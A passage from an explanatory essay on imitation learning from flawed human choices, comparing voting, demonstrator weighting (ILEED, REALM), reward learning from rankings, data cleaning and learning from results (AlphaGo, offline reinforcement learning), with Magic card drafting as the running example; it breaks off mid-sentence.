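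They attribute the third version's failure to a lack of diversity. They hypothesize that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random slips. The 1500-rated player's remaining faults would be gaps in understanding that others at that level share. To check this, they measured the *entropy* of players' moves in common positions, which is high when players spread their choices over many moves and low when they concentrate on a few. Entropy was highest in the data from players rated up to 1000 and lowest in the data from players rated up to 1500.

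This is consistent with the hypothesis but doesn't establish it. The measure covers only positions that occurred more than 100 times, which excludes most of the middlegame. It also treats disagreement between two good openings the same as disagreement between a good move and a blunder, although a vote can correct only the second kind. A network of this size that isn't given the board position might also stall at around 1500 whatever games it learns from, which would explain the three results equally well. Training a larger network on the same games would help distinguish between these explanations.

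In spring 2025, more than 143,000 Chess.com users drew a game with Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, as TarjeiJS reported in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*. The crowd chose its moves by popular vote, and each side had 24 hours per move, according to Michigan Public (2025). The draw provides little evidence that independent errors cancel out, because the voters' choices may not have been independent. The Week in Chess' *Magnus vs The World drawn in 33 moves* (2025) mentions that the crowd had "mentor advisors", so many voters may have been following the same advice.

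### When the people who know supply more of the labels

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a follow-up experiment in which the researchers controlled the mistakes. They built a network of facts about fictional people and places, then gave each simulated expert its own version with some facts replaced by false ones. They trained the language model GPT-2 on paragraphs generated from these versions. With 100 experts who each had 20% of the facts right, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' own.

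The researchers drew each expert's false facts independently, so this confirms the theory under the assumption most favourable to it. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that people who don't know a subject often share misconceptions about it. They therefore describe a second route, *skill selection*, which works even when misconceptions are shared, as long as people speak more often about what they know. For example, lawyers comment on legal questions more than cryptographers do, so a model that imitates everyone's comments on law is mostly imitating lawyers.

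Under skill selection, demonstrators are no longer assumed to be equally likely to have supplied any label, so the proof that sampling can't beat the best demonstrator no longer applies. Suppose drafter X finds the best card 90% of the time in red decks and 50% in blue ones, and drafter Y does the reverse. If they face both equally often, each is right 70% of the time. But if X supplied 80% of the recorded picks for red decks and Y supplied 80% of those for blue decks, a clone that samples at the original frequencies is right 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82% of the time, which beats both drafters without any vote.

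For two demonstrators a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that this kind of improvement requires

E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > 0,

where r is a demonstrator's expected reward in a situation, g is the chance that the demonstrator supplied the label there, and E averages over the test situations. In words, the better demonstrator in a situation has to be the one who tends to supply the label. In their experiment, simulated experts who knew as little as 1% of the facts could produce a nearly perfect model, provided there were enough of them and they mostly wrote about what they knew.

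Drafting leaves less room for self-selection than writing does, because a commentator can stay silent about a subject but a drafter has to take a card from every pack. Some selection may still happen. Players who are good at red decks probably end up with red pools more often, so a clone that sees the pool would learn red picks mostly from them. At the first pick, the pool is empty and everyone contributes equally.

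### How far people share their mistakes

Researchers need situations where they know the right answer to find out whether errors are random or shared. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) uses chess endgames. Computers have solved every position with six pieces or fewer by working backwards from final positions, and a *tablebase* lists the result of each position under perfect play. A blunder is a move that turns a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss.

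They collected 24.6 million moves by amateurs, mostly from games with three minutes per player, and 880,000 from international tournaments. For each position, they divided the number of possible blunders by the number of legal moves. This ratio, the *blunder potential*, is the chance that a player who moved at random would blunder.

The position mattered much more than the player. In a balanced sample of amateurs' blunders and sound moves, a model using only the blunder potential classified 73% correctly. A model using only the two players' ratings classified 55% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. A model using a full description of the position's difficulty reached 75%, and adding the ratings did not improve it. Among amateurs rated from 1200 to 1800, the weakest players blundered less often than the strongest players did when the strongest faced positions with a blunder potential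 0.2 higher.

So human errors cluster, as they would if the position were the shared influence S in the voting theorem. But a vote fails only where a wrong move attracts more players than any right one, and Anderson and colleagues recorded whether players blundered, not whether they all chose the same blunder. Their data suggest that the vote would usually survive. They found that the blunder rate roughly follows

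β / (c − (c − 1)β),

where β is the blunder potential and c measures how strongly players favour sound moves over blunders. The best fit was c ≈ 15 for amateurs and c ≈ 100 for the tournament players. In a position with ten legal moves and only one sound one, β is 0.9 and the formula gives amateurs a blunder rate of 37.5%. The other 62.5% find the right move, and it wins the vote. With one sound move out of twenty, about 44% find it, and the vote fails only if a single blunder attracts more than 44%.

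Some positions depart from these averages. In several of the most common positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker players. The player to move had a forced win and could do no worse than a draw, so there was no strategic reason to give up the win. Weighting demonstrators by skill would make a clone worse in such positions.

American football may be a case where nearly everyone is wrong in the same direction. Each year, National Football League teams take turns choosing new players, starting with the weakest team, and they can trade their places in the order. In *The Loser's Curse*, Massey and Thaler (2012) used 407 such trades from 1983 to 2008 to estimate how much teams valued each pick. Teams valued the tenth pick about half as much as the first, and the last pick of the first round about a quarter as much.

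They compared these prices with what teams got from the picks. For each player they estimated what a veteran of the same quality would have cost and subtracted the player's actual pay, which counts towards a league-wide limit on team salaries. This surplus rose through most of the first round. It averaged about $1.02 million a season for first-round players and $1.17 million for second-round players. The first pick brought in the best players on average, but they were so expensive that it had the lowest surplus in the round.

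Massey and Thaler also ran a simpler test that didn't require dollar estimates. They listed 8,526 trades that teams could have made between 1991 and 2004 by exchanging one first-round pick for two later ones at the usual rate. On average, the two later players together started 5.4 more games per season than the one earlier player, and 74% of the trades would have gained starts. Teams would have lost almost no selections for the Pro Bowl, the league's all-star game. This is partly because teams can't judge prospects as finely as the trading rate implies. A player had only a 52% chance of starting more games than the next one chosen at the same position.

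Massey and Thaler argue that several familiar biases push teams the same way. People make forecasts that are too extreme, trust their own judgement too much, and fear missing out on a star. A chart of draft-pick values brought teams into closer agreement. Mike McCoy, a part-owner of the Dallas Cowboys, made it in 1991 by fitting a curve to trades from the previous few years, only to describe how teams had been trading. Staff who moved to other clubs took the chart with them, and teams began to use it to negotiate. Between 1983 and 2008, the typical gap between trades and the chart's values fell by half.

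McCoy's chart in effect imitated the league's trades. It smoothed out the differences between individual deals but kept any bias they shared. Teams then treated the chart as a guide to what they should do, which made later trades less independent. A new model trained on those trades would show even more agreement among them, but the added agreement would not be evidence that the prices were right.

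Brill and Wyner (2024), in *The Loser's Curse and the Critical Role of the Utility Function*, dispute that the teams were wrong. They argue that the prices look rational if a team wants the best chance of finding one of the few players who can transform it, rather than the highest average surplus. Massey and Thaler had anticipated part of this objection. They found that surplus still rose through the first round even when they doubled the estimated value of the league's seven or so most elite players each season. It is well established that teams lean the same way, but whether this is an error depends on what they should be maximising.

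Draft logs have no tablebase, so nobody can count shared errors in *Magic* as Anderson and colleagues could in chess. Drafters may well share some, because many consult the same 17Lands win rates, much as football teams consulted the same chart. Witten's program also hints at shared errors, since it made worse picks after training on Draftsim's larger archive. Witten, again the only judge, thought this was because Draftsim's users drafted worse with nothing at stake. If their mistakes had been independent, the extra drafts should have made the most popular card a more reliable guide.

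## The view that flawed choices must be weighted or corrected

A third group of researchers would still learn from flawed choices but trust some less than others. They see a recorded choice as evidence about which choice is good, stronger or weaker depending on who made the choice and what mistakes that person tends to make.

Each method needs extra information to judge reliability. This can be the players' past results, who made each choice, a ranking of whole demonstrations, or an assumption about what errors look like.

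### Choosing players by their record

The most direct method is to train only on players who usually win. In *Learning to Draft*, a talk about draft models for 40 recent *Magic* sets, Daniel Brooks describes training small neural networks on winning players' picks from 17Lands. Ward puts their pick agreement at roughly 70%.

A builder who selects players by win rate needs a long record of their games, because luck has a large effect on a short one. Keeping single games or drafts that happened to go well is a different method, closer to learning from results. 17Lands sorts its users into three tiers, who win about 60%, 55% and 50% of their games, according to MTG Arena Zone. Suppose half of all players truly win 60% of the time and half win 50%, and a builder keeps those who won at least 55 of their last 100 games. About 87% of the stronger players and 18% of the weaker ones pass. Roughly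 five in six of the remaining players are strong, up from one in two.

Stronger players also seem to be more predictable. *ANA*, a drafting model trained on 13.9 million 17Lands picks, has a setting for the player's rank. Its pick agreement rises from 64.9% for bronze, the lowest rank, to 70.9% for mythic, the highest. This could be because players make fewer random errors as they improve. It could also be because stronger players rely more on the same published win rates, in which case they may share the same mistakes.

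Selection can't remove a mistake that the selected players still make. In the three-card example, where B is the best card, suppose winning players take A 45% of the time, B 40% and C 15%. A clone that samples from their picks wins 54.9% of its games instead of 54.5%, so selection helps. But A is still the most common pick, so a draft assistant that recommends the most common pick still wrongly recommends A.

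Defenders of selection can reply that it can be worthwhile without removing every error. The sampled clone did improve, and a larger gap between the two groups would have ranked B first. They can also avoid selection's main drawback, losing data, by training on everyone and then requesting a strong player's pick, as Ward does. Neither reply helps with a card that the strongest players also misjudge.

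### A penalty on rare cards

Brooks identifies one such error, a "tendency to overvalue high-rarity cards", and counters it with an extra term in the training loss. The talk's summary doesn't give the formula. A simple version would add a penalty proportional to the probability that the policy gives to rare cards:

L = −Σ p_a ln q_a + λ · Σ q_r,

where p is the human share, q is the policy's probability, and the second sum covers only the rare cards in the pack. The builder chooses λ, the size of the penalty.

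Suppose A is the only rare card in the three-card pack. With λ = 0, the policy matches the human shares of 50%, 30% and 20%. At λ ≈ 0.53, A and B tie at 37.5% each, and with λ = 1 the policy takes A 29% of the time, B 42% and C 28%. The penalty corrects the shared error, which selecting better players did not. It also lowers pick agreement from 50% to 30%, so a builder who judged the model by agreement would think the correction had made it worse.

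The picks contain no information about the right value of λ. If A were a rare card that deserved its popularity, the same penalty would produce the same shares, and the model would pass the best card. A hand-written correction therefore adds its author's opinion to the model, in this case that players overrate rare cards by a certain amount.

Taking a weak rare card may also not always be a misjudgement. wotc_Cromulous, an account belonging to the game's publisher, Wizards of the Coast, wrote that players in Quick Draft, where they draft against bots, are more likely to take rares to build their collections, while players in Premier Draft are more likely to choose cards that help them win. If so, a penalty that suits one format would be too large or too small in the other.

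One reply is that training without a penalty also rests on an opinion, that players value rare cards correctly. With an explicit penalty term, other people can at least inspect the assumption and change it. A builder could also set λ by checking how often decks containing the rare cards players favour win. That would make the correction less arbitrary, but it would use game results to decide which picks were wrong.

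### Estimating skill from who made each choice

Selection by record requires somebody to have kept score. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, proposed a method called ILEED that needs only the identity of the person behind each choice. It assumes that a demonstrator sometimes makes a skilled choice and otherwise guesses at random. For a situation with K options, demonstrator i chooses option a with probability

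π_i(a | s) = ρ_i · π*(a | s) + (1 − ρ_i)/K,

where π* is the skilled policy that training tries to recover and ρ_i is the demonstrator's *expertise*, a number between 0 and 1. If π* always takes the best of four cards, a drafter with expertise 0.9 takes it 92.5% of the time (90% plus a quarter of 10%). A drafter with expertise 0.1 takes it 32.5% of the time.

Training adjusts π* and all the expertise values together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. No one has to label the good demonstrators. If a drafter's picks fit a pattern that π* has also learned from other people's picks, the drafter's estimated expertise rises, and π* then moves closer to that drafter's choices. Expertise can also vary with the situation, so a drafter can be good at red decks and poor at blue ones. The method represents each situation as a list of the skills it requires and each demonstrator as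 a list of strengths, and compares the two lists.

The effect on training is easy to work out. Ordinary behavioural cloning gives every recorded choice a weight of 1. Under the mixture, the weight becomes

w = ρq / (ρq + (1 − ρ)/K),

where q is the probability that the current policy gives to the recorded choice. This is the probability that the choice came from skill and not from a guess. With four options and q = 0.5, a choice by a demonstrator with expertise 0.9 has a weight of 0.95, and one by a demonstrator with expertise 0.1 has a weight of 0.18. If q is only 0.05, the expert's weight falls to 0.64. So even an expert has less influence when making a choice the policy didn't expect, which is a drawback if the expert has noticed something that the policy has missed.

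The mixture can't always separate skill from taste. Demonstrators would pick A, B and C 50%, 30% and 20% of the time if they had expertise 1 and wanted exactly those shares, but also if they had expertise 0.4 and a skilled policy that takes A 75% of the time, B 25% and C never. Beliaev and colleagues prove that the method recovers the true policy if it is given the skills each situation requires, those requirements overlap enough between situations, and the demonstrators differ in suitable ways. In practice, the method has to estimate the requirements as well.

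Both explanations also put A first. Random guessing adds the same amount to every option, so subtracting it can't change their order. So if people's errors are random guesses, a plain clone with unlimited data already ranks the right choice first, as in the voting argument of Zhang and colleagues. Estimating expertise can still help when data is scarce, when a builder wants to sample from the policy, or when errors aren't random guesses but the good demonstrators are consistent enough to stand out.

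ILEED succeeded most clearly when data were scarce and the demonstrators' skill was very uneven. In one grid-world game about avoiding obstacles, Beliaev and colleagues trained on ten simulated demonstrators, of whom one acted well 99% of the time and nine acted almost entirely at random. The clone earned an average reward of 0.18 and ILEED earned 0.91. In another experiment, each of three demonstrators was an expert at one task and acted almost at random in the other two. The best of them averaged 0.44 across the tasks, while ILEED combined their strengths and averaged 0.70. When all three were experts at every task, ILEED did slightly worse than they did, averaging 0.89 to their 0.94.

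The evidence from people is less clear. Six human operators had guided a robot arm to pick up a square nut and place it on a rod. Two were good, two were average and two were poor. Beliaev and colleagues compared ILEED with a clone with a memory of earlier steps.

| Operators used for training | Success rate, clone | Success rate, ILEED |
|---|---|---|
| Two poor | 39.3% | 46.7% |
| Two middling | 45.3% | 53.3% |
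| Two good | 66.0% | 72.7% |
| All six | 78.0% | 78.0% |

ILEED did better by an average of 4.8 percentage points across all the combinations tested. The gain was largest with two operators from the same group and disappeared with all six operators. If it came from telling good operators from poor ones, it should have been largest with all six. Perhaps the method mostly helps by discounting odd movements when there are few demonstrations. Each figure averages only three training runs, so the pattern could also be chance.

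Beliaev and colleagues used chess to check the expertise estimates. They sorted players into five groups by rating and gave the method each group's moves in endgames with only kings and pawns, but not the ratings. The estimates rose with rating, from 0.9207 for the weakest group to 0.9329 for the strongest, although the top two groups differed by just 0.0001.

A builder can't apply this directly to individual drafters in the 17Lands files because, as Ward notes, the public data omits player identity. The builder could treat each win-rate bucket as one demonstrator, much as the chess test did with rating groups. But that would estimate the skill of the bucket, which the log already approximates, and would not identify the drafters in it who play well but draft badly.

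### What happens when the unreliable demonstrators agree

Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, applied the same mixture to language models. Companies often pay many people, called annotators, to label texts or answer questions, then fine-tune an already trained model by training it further on these examples. REALM learns one expertise value for each annotator during fine-tuning. After training, it discards these values and uses only the model.

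Ghiasvand and colleagues tested REALM on a real dataset of judgements about whether Wikipedia comments were personal attacks. They chose the 150 annotators who agreed least with the reference answers and the 150 who agreed most. With one label per comment, the mid-sized model reached 84.7% accuracy with ordinary fine-tuning and 92.4% with REALM. With all the labels, it reached 84.9% when fine-tuned on the majority vote and 93.5% with REALM. Training on the reference answers themselves gave 96.3%. REALM made almost no difference on another dataset, labelled by trained annotators of similar quality. The gain therefore depends on annotators differing a lot in quality, and the researchers had made those differences unusually large in the Wikipedia data.

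Their simulations come closer to testing shared error. One used PIQA, a set of two-option questions about everyday physics. Three simulated annotators each labelled a separate part of the data, one with 90% accuracy and two with 10%. The two inaccurate annotators chose the wrong answer far more often than they would have by guessing, and because each question had only one wrong answer, they followed the same wrong pattern. About 63% of the training labels were wrong.

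Ordinary fine-tuning of the largest model gave 26.3% accuracy, well below a coin toss. REALM reached 76.5%, close to the 77.8% the model reached when trained on the true answers. This appears to disprove the claim that weighting fails when most demonstrators err together.

However, the labels alone can't explain that result, because they fit the wrong policy better under REALM's formula. If the policy gives the true answers, the good annotator's labels are easy to predict, the other two annotators look like random guessers, and the average loss per label is about 0.57. If the policy gives the opposite answers, the two bad annotators are easy to predict and the loss falls to 0.45. If the method had to find the best fit from scratch, it would give the bad annotators high expertise and learn to answer wrongly.

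The method probably worked because of the language model's earlier training. That training presumably covered enough about physical objects for the model, Flan-T5, to give the good annotator's answers higher probability from the start, and the expertise values then moved in that annotator's favour. When Ghiasvand and colleagues made the expertise values learn 50 times more slowly, the mid-sized model's accuracy on PIQA fell from 65.7% to 40.9%, because the model had learned the wrong labels before the method could discount them. A draft network that starts from random weights has no such earlier training.

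The defenders have a better case when there are more than two options. Ghiasvand and colleagues also simulated errors that tend towards one particular wrong answer. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions with four options, the two bad annotators gave the same wrong answer a little over half the time, and the good annotator gave the right one 90% of the time. The largest model reached 57.8% accuracy with ordinary fine-tuning, 69.0% with REALM, and 71.6% when trained on the true answers. The good annotator was more consistent than the two bad ones, so the labels would favour the true answers even without prior knowledge.

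A further simulation used what the researchers call systematic errors, but it provides little evidence about errors that annotators share. The researchers shifted each annotator's wrong answers by a fixed number of places, and this number differed between annotators, so their errors differed too. On questions with two or three options, the published formula turns some of the intended errors into right answers. For example, shifting an answer two places when there are only two options returns it to the original option.

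In all of these tests, the mixture treats consistency as a sign of expertise, which works well when unskilled people scatter their choices. But drafters who all follow the same mistaken ranking of the cards are also very consistent, so the method would give them high expertise. It could also treat someone who correctly disagreed with the ranking as a guesser.

### Learning a reward from ranked demonstrations

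Even when the demonstrators are weighted better, the policy still imitates the best of what they did. In 2019, Daniel Brown, Wonjoon Goo and colleagues introduced T-REX, a method for going beyond that. It uses demonstrations that somebody has ranked from worst to best. It tries to learn what makes one better than another, then looks for behaviour that has more of that quality than any of the demonstrations.

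First, a person or program ranks the demonstrations. A network then learns a *reward*, a score r(s) for every situation, so that higher-ranked demonstrations get higher totals. Write R(τ) for the sum of the scores along a demonstration τ. For every pair in which τ_j ranks above τ_i, training adds the loss

−ln [ exp(R(τ_j)) / (exp(R(τ_i)) + exp(R(τ_j))) ].

The fraction is the network's estimated probability that τ_j is the better demonstration. If the better demonstration has a total of 3 and the worse one a total of 2, the probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If the totals are reversed, the loss is 1.31, and training moves them towards the right order. Finally, reinforcement learning trains a new policy to maximize the learned reward.

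Suppose three recordings, ranked from worst to best, show a simulated robot walking two, four and six metres before it falls. A clone trained on them would learn to walk a few metres and fall over. A reward network could learn from the ranking that farther is better, and reinforcement learning could then find a way to walk ten metres. T-REX, which uses this approach, often scored more than twice as high as its best demonstration on Atari games and simulated robots.

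D-REX, which Brown, Goo and Scott Niekum published the following year, does not need a person to do the ranking. It trains an ordinary clone on the demonstrations and runs it many times, replacing a growing share of its actions with random ones. It assumes that the clone performs worse as the randomness increases, so it ranks runs with less randomness higher. The rest of the procedure is the same as in T-REX.

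That assumption can fail when demonstrators share an error. In the three-card example, a clone that always takes the most popular card picks A and wins 54% of its games. A drafter who chose among the three cards at random would win 54.3%, because they would sometimes take B. D-REX would rank the random picks lower and assign A a higher reward than B. Random picks over a whole draft would still produce a terrible deck, so the overall ranking could be right even though the rewards for this pack were wrong.

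T-REX can overcome an error that drafters share if the ranking of their drafts doesn't repeat it. Suppose only a few drafters took B, but a judge ranked their drafts above similar ones with A. The reward network could then learn to score B above A, even though few drafters chose it. If the judge also undervalues B, the network learns the same error. Going beyond the demonstrations is also risky. If the better-ranked decks contained four removal spells (cards that destroy an opponent's creatures) and the worse ones two, the learned reward might favour a deck with fifteen removal spells and almost no creatures.

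Later work has tried to relax these requirements. In 2020, Letian Chen, Rohan Paleja and Matthew Gombolay fitted a curve to how performance falls as D-REX adds randomness, so that their method could learn both the ranking of demonstrations and how much worse each one was. In 2025, Beliaev and Ramtin Pedarsani combined reward learning with ILEED's idea of estimating each demonstrator's expertise, which makes a ranking unnecessary. Developers of language models use the same pairwise formula to learn a reward from people's preferences between two answers, but Ghiasvand and colleagues point out that the learned reward adds its own noise and bias.

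As Beliaev and colleagues stress, T-REX and D-REX also need an environment to try out new behaviour in. For robots, a simulator can provide one. Using T-REX for drafting would require simulated opponents, and the policy could learn to exploit their habits, much as people drafting *Throne of Eldraine* did with the bots they faced.

### Cleaning the record

The last approach corrects individual entries without knowing who made them or how well anyone did. *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning with Diffusion Models* (Chen, Yong and Sun, 2025) describes one such method for robots. A faulty sensor or an unsteady motor can corrupt a robot's recording even if the operator did everything right. The method tries to repair suspicious entries, whereas earlier methods mostly gave them less weight.

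The method first compresses each recorded state and action into a short list of numbers. It then compares how crowded the area around each entry is with how crowded the areas around its neighbours are. An entry that is more isolated than its neighbours is probably an error. Comparing entries only with their neighbours protects rare but essential movements, such as a robot's hand closing on an object, because those entries form a small cluster of their own.

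The method labels the more typical half of the states as clean and the other half as noisy, and does the same separately for the actions. It uses the clean entries to train two diffusion models, networks that learn to remove noise from data. One repairs actions labeled noisy, using the states in which they occurred, and the other repairs states labeled noisy, using the actions taken in them. An ordinary imitation method then trains on the clean and repaired entries.

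Labelling a fixed half of the data as noisy is cautious, but it leads to many unnecessary repairs. If noise had corrupted 10% of the actions, the method would wrongly label at least 40 of every 100 actions as noisy, or four-fifths of those it tried to repair. If the labels for states and actions are independent, only a quarter of the state-action pairs have both parts labelled clean. Even so, Chen and colleagues report that their method outperformed existing ones on every task they tried, including robot arms, robot hands and walking. It also kept its advantage when the added noise pushed values in one direction.

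That last result doesn't extend to an error that most demonstrators make. The method assumes that at least half of the entries are sound and treats whatever is typical as correct. If most drafters with a certain pool wrongly take A, the method treats the minority's correct picks of B as noise. Repairing them would turn some of the few correct picks in the record into incorrect ones.

Chen and colleagues could fairly answer that they set out to fix faulty recordings, not bad judgement. The closest equivalent in a draft log is a misclick, and a data-cleaning method might well catch one when a player who has taken only red and black cards suddenly takes a weak green one. But a player who takes a strong green card because earlier players seem to be passing green can look much the same, especially when the model is given only the current pack and pool.

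## The view that results should replace human choices

In the three-card example, only a minority of players pick B, but decks win more games after B than after A. A data-cleaning method may treat those picks as noise, but someone who looks only at results would prefer B. On this view, each recorded choice is an unplanned experiment, and the games that followed are its result. Most players can be wrong about B without making the estimate of its results unreliable, provided that enough of the others picked it.

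In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) make the general case against rewards based on "human prejudgement", where an expert scores an action without seeing its consequences. For example, an expert might score a cake recipe when the system could instead ask people who had eaten the cake. A system that trains on the expert's scores can't discover a recipe that the expert would underrate.

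Imitation also passes on mistaken ideas that everyone shares. Silver and Sutton imagine a system trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago, which might explain physical events as the work of spirits. People corrected such ideas by testing them against the world, and Silver and Sutton think machines will have to do the same. A vote among demonstrators wouldn't correct a shared mistake, because it can't select a choice that nobody made.

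### AlphaGo's two rounds of training

Go is a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. A typical position has about 250 legal moves, so a program can't examine every continuation. DeepMind's program AlphaGo used a network to suggest moves. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, first trained this network to imitate human players, using 30 million positions from KGS, an online Go server. It matched 57.0% of human moves in a test set, up from 44.4% for the best earlier system. At this stage, agreement with human moves was a good guide to strength, since small gains in accuracy produced large gains in play.

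The researchers then copied the network and retrained the copy on results. It played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, and each game gave a result z of +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. For every move a that the network had made in a situation s, training adjusted the network in the direction that increases

z · ln p(a | s),

where p is the probability the network gave to that move. A win makes all of the network's moves in that game more probable, and a loss makes them all less probable. This sounds crude, because a player can blunder and still win. But suppose a blunder cuts the chance of winning from 50% to 40%. In 100 games with the blunder, training encourages it 40 times and discourages it 60 times, so on balance it becomes rarer.

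The retrained network won more than 80% of its games against the human-trained one. Without looking ahead, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program. The best earlier network trained only on human moves had won 11% of its games against Pachi.

Human moves remained useful for guiding AlphaGo's search through possible continuations during matches. The network trained on them was better than the retrained one at selecting which moves to search. Silver and colleagues presume that this is because people consider a range of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1.

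### AlphaGo Zero

The next program used no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, gave AlphaGo Zero the rules and a network with random weights, then had it play against itself. For each position, the network produces a probability p for every move and an estimate v of who will win. A search then runs 1,600 simulations, which favour moves that the network considers probable or that have turned out well so far. The share of simulations that go to each move, π, is usually a better policy than p. After the game, when the winner z is known, training reduces

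(z − v)² − Σ π_a ln p_a, summing over the legal moves a,

plus a small term that keeps the network's weights from growing too large. The second part is the log loss from behavioural cloning, with the search's shares in place of the human shares. So AlphaGo Zero also learns by imitation, but its demonstrator is its own search, which improves as the network does.

After three days of training and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. Master used the same learning algorithm as Zero, but it started from human moves and relied on hand-designed features that Zero lacked. The match therefore shows that a program can do without a human start, but not that the human start did any harm, because the features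 also differed.

A more direct comparison used a network of the same design trained on human games from KGS. The table shows how often each network ranked the professional's move first, and its average squared error in predicting who won professional games (lower is better).

| Network | Professional moves matched | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Human-trained, 20 blocks of layers | 54.3% | 0.207 |
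| Self-taught, 20 blocks, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-taught, 40 blocks, 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The human-trained network predicted professionals' moves better, yet the self-taught player was beating it within the first 24 hours of training. (The paper's text says the human-trained network was also better at predicting winners, but the errors in its table show the reverse.)

This is good evidence that the policy with the higher pick agreement can be the weaker player. It is weaker evidence about copying experts, because amateurs played the KGS games and professionals played only the test games. Agreement and strength can also rise together. The self-taught networks came to match about half of the professionals' moves without seeing any, and the larger network played better and matched more of them.

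Some of the disagreement came from moves that people had overlooked. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals play, but later chose previously unknown variations over them. Because people hadn't known these variations, no weighting of human games could have ranked them first.

Much of the program's strength also depended on its ability to simulate Go exactly. The larger network was rated 3,055 when it played its most probable move without searching and 5,185 when it searched, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

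### Drafting by self-play

A drafting program could learn in the same way if a simulator could run millions of drafts and the games that follow. This has worked in *Legends of Code and Magic*, a simple card game for research in which players build a deck and then play with it. *Mastering Strategy Card Game (Hearthstone) with Improved Techniques* (2023) reports that most earlier programs trained the deck-building policy while holding the playing policy fixed, and then did the reverse.

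In *Mastering Strategy Card Game (Legends of Code and Magic) via End-to-End Policy*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained card choice and card play together, so that each win or loss shaped both. Their program, ByteRL, learned by playing against a mixture of its own earlier versions. It came first in both tracks of a 2022 competition, winning 84.4% and 94.6% of its games. The runners-up won 75.0% and 73.6%.

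*Magic* is much harder to simulate. Bertram and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that the research game's cards are simple, and that a similar program for the commercial game *Hearthstone* worked only with a heavily restricted choice of cards. They judged that learning to draft and play at the same time was not yet practical for unrestricted games whose cards keep changing.

*Causal Reinforcement Learning for Complex Card Games* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer simulator for *Magic* that is still far from a full draft environment. It has 56 of the game's more than 27,000 cards and five ready-made decks, with no drafting. A standard reinforcement learning method won 67.8% of its games with an aggressive red deck but only 20.6% with a slow, defensive one. These figures are rough because they come from only two training runs per deck.

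If a drafting program learned from games played by such an agent, it would probably learn to avoid defensive cards, because the agent loses with them. It would then pick up the agent's weaknesses instead of people's. An agent that played better would fix this, but building one requires first solving how to play the game, which is harder than drafting.

### Learning from logged results

A builder without a simulator can still use the results in the log. A clone is trained to copy a pick of C even when the player lost, whereas a method that learns from results can count the loss as evidence against C. Such a method can learn from mistakes in the record, provided the record also contains better choices to compare them with.

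The usual approach estimates an action value, Q, for each choice and works backwards from the end of the sequence:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + the average of max Q(s′, a′) over the situations s′ that can follow.

Here r is the immediate reward, which in a draft is zero until the last pick, and the maximum is over the cards a′ available at the next pick. This lets the method combine good parts of different drafts. Suppose most players who take Clockwork Drawbridge early never pick up the cards that work well with it, but a few do and win. The method values the Drawbridge by the best continuation in the log rather than the usual one.

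The same maximum also favours cards with lucky results. Suppose a pack holds A, B and ten cards that players almost never take. Each of the ten is truly worth 52%, and the log contains 25 games for each. With so few games, a card's observed win rate is typically off by about 10 points, and the luckiest of the ten will show about 67% on average. A policy that takes the card with the highest estimate would therefore pick a bad card over B. New trials would correct the estimate, but a learner with a fixed log can't run them. The inflated estimate also raises the estimated values of the earlier picks that led to it.

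Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, analyse a method that subtracts a penalty from each estimate, with a larger penalty for choices that are rare in the log. A simple version subtracts twice the typical error, which lowers the lucky card's estimate from 67% to 47%. If the log has 2,500 games for B and 10,000 for A, B's estimate falls only to 55% and A's to 53%, so the policy correctly takes B. Other methods instead penalise the policy for departing from what the demonstrators did.

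Such caution also keeps a good rare card's score too low at first. If one of the ten rare cards were truly worth 60%, the log would need roughly 400 games with it before its score matched B's. So this method can correct a shared error when a sizeable minority of players avoided it, as with B, but not when hardly anyone did.

### When logged results beat cloning

Kumar and colleagues measure how well a log covers good play with a number C. For each situation and choice, they divide how often an optimal policy would reach that situation and make that choice by how often both happen in the log. C is the largest of these ratios. If players take the optimal card 30% of the time at the first pick, the ratio there is 1/0.3, or about 3.3. If they do the same at each of five picks in a row, only about one draft in 400 contains all five optimal picks, and the ratio rises to about 400.

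In their worst-case analysis, part of a clone's shortfall grows with C − 1 and with the horizon, and more data does not remove it. The shortfall of offline reinforcement learning shrinks towards zero as the log grows, as long as C is finite, which requires players to have made each of the optimal choices at least sometimes.

Learning from results has no general advantage over cloning when the data comes from a perfect expert. It does better when demonstrators make mistakes but their data still includes the good choices, especially over long sequences. It can also do better with near-expert data if only a few decisions are critical. For example, a robot can cross a wide room by many routes but has to steer precisely through the doorway. The robot can learn from rewards which routes are equally good, while a clone has to learn the demonstrator's exact route.

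Drafts meet some of these conditions. The reward comes at the end, and many picks hardly matter because the card never goes into the deck. But the proof about critical decisions assumes roughly one such decision per sequence, and a draft probably has several.

The experiments show how much depends on the data. On three simulated robot-arm tasks, cloning a scripted expert succeeded 14.5%, 17.4% and 33.2% of the time. Offline reinforcement learning on an equal amount of data from a noisier version of the expert succeeded 85.7%, 90.3% and 92.4% of the time. With human demonstrations of tasks for a simulated robot hand, the advantage mostly disappeared:

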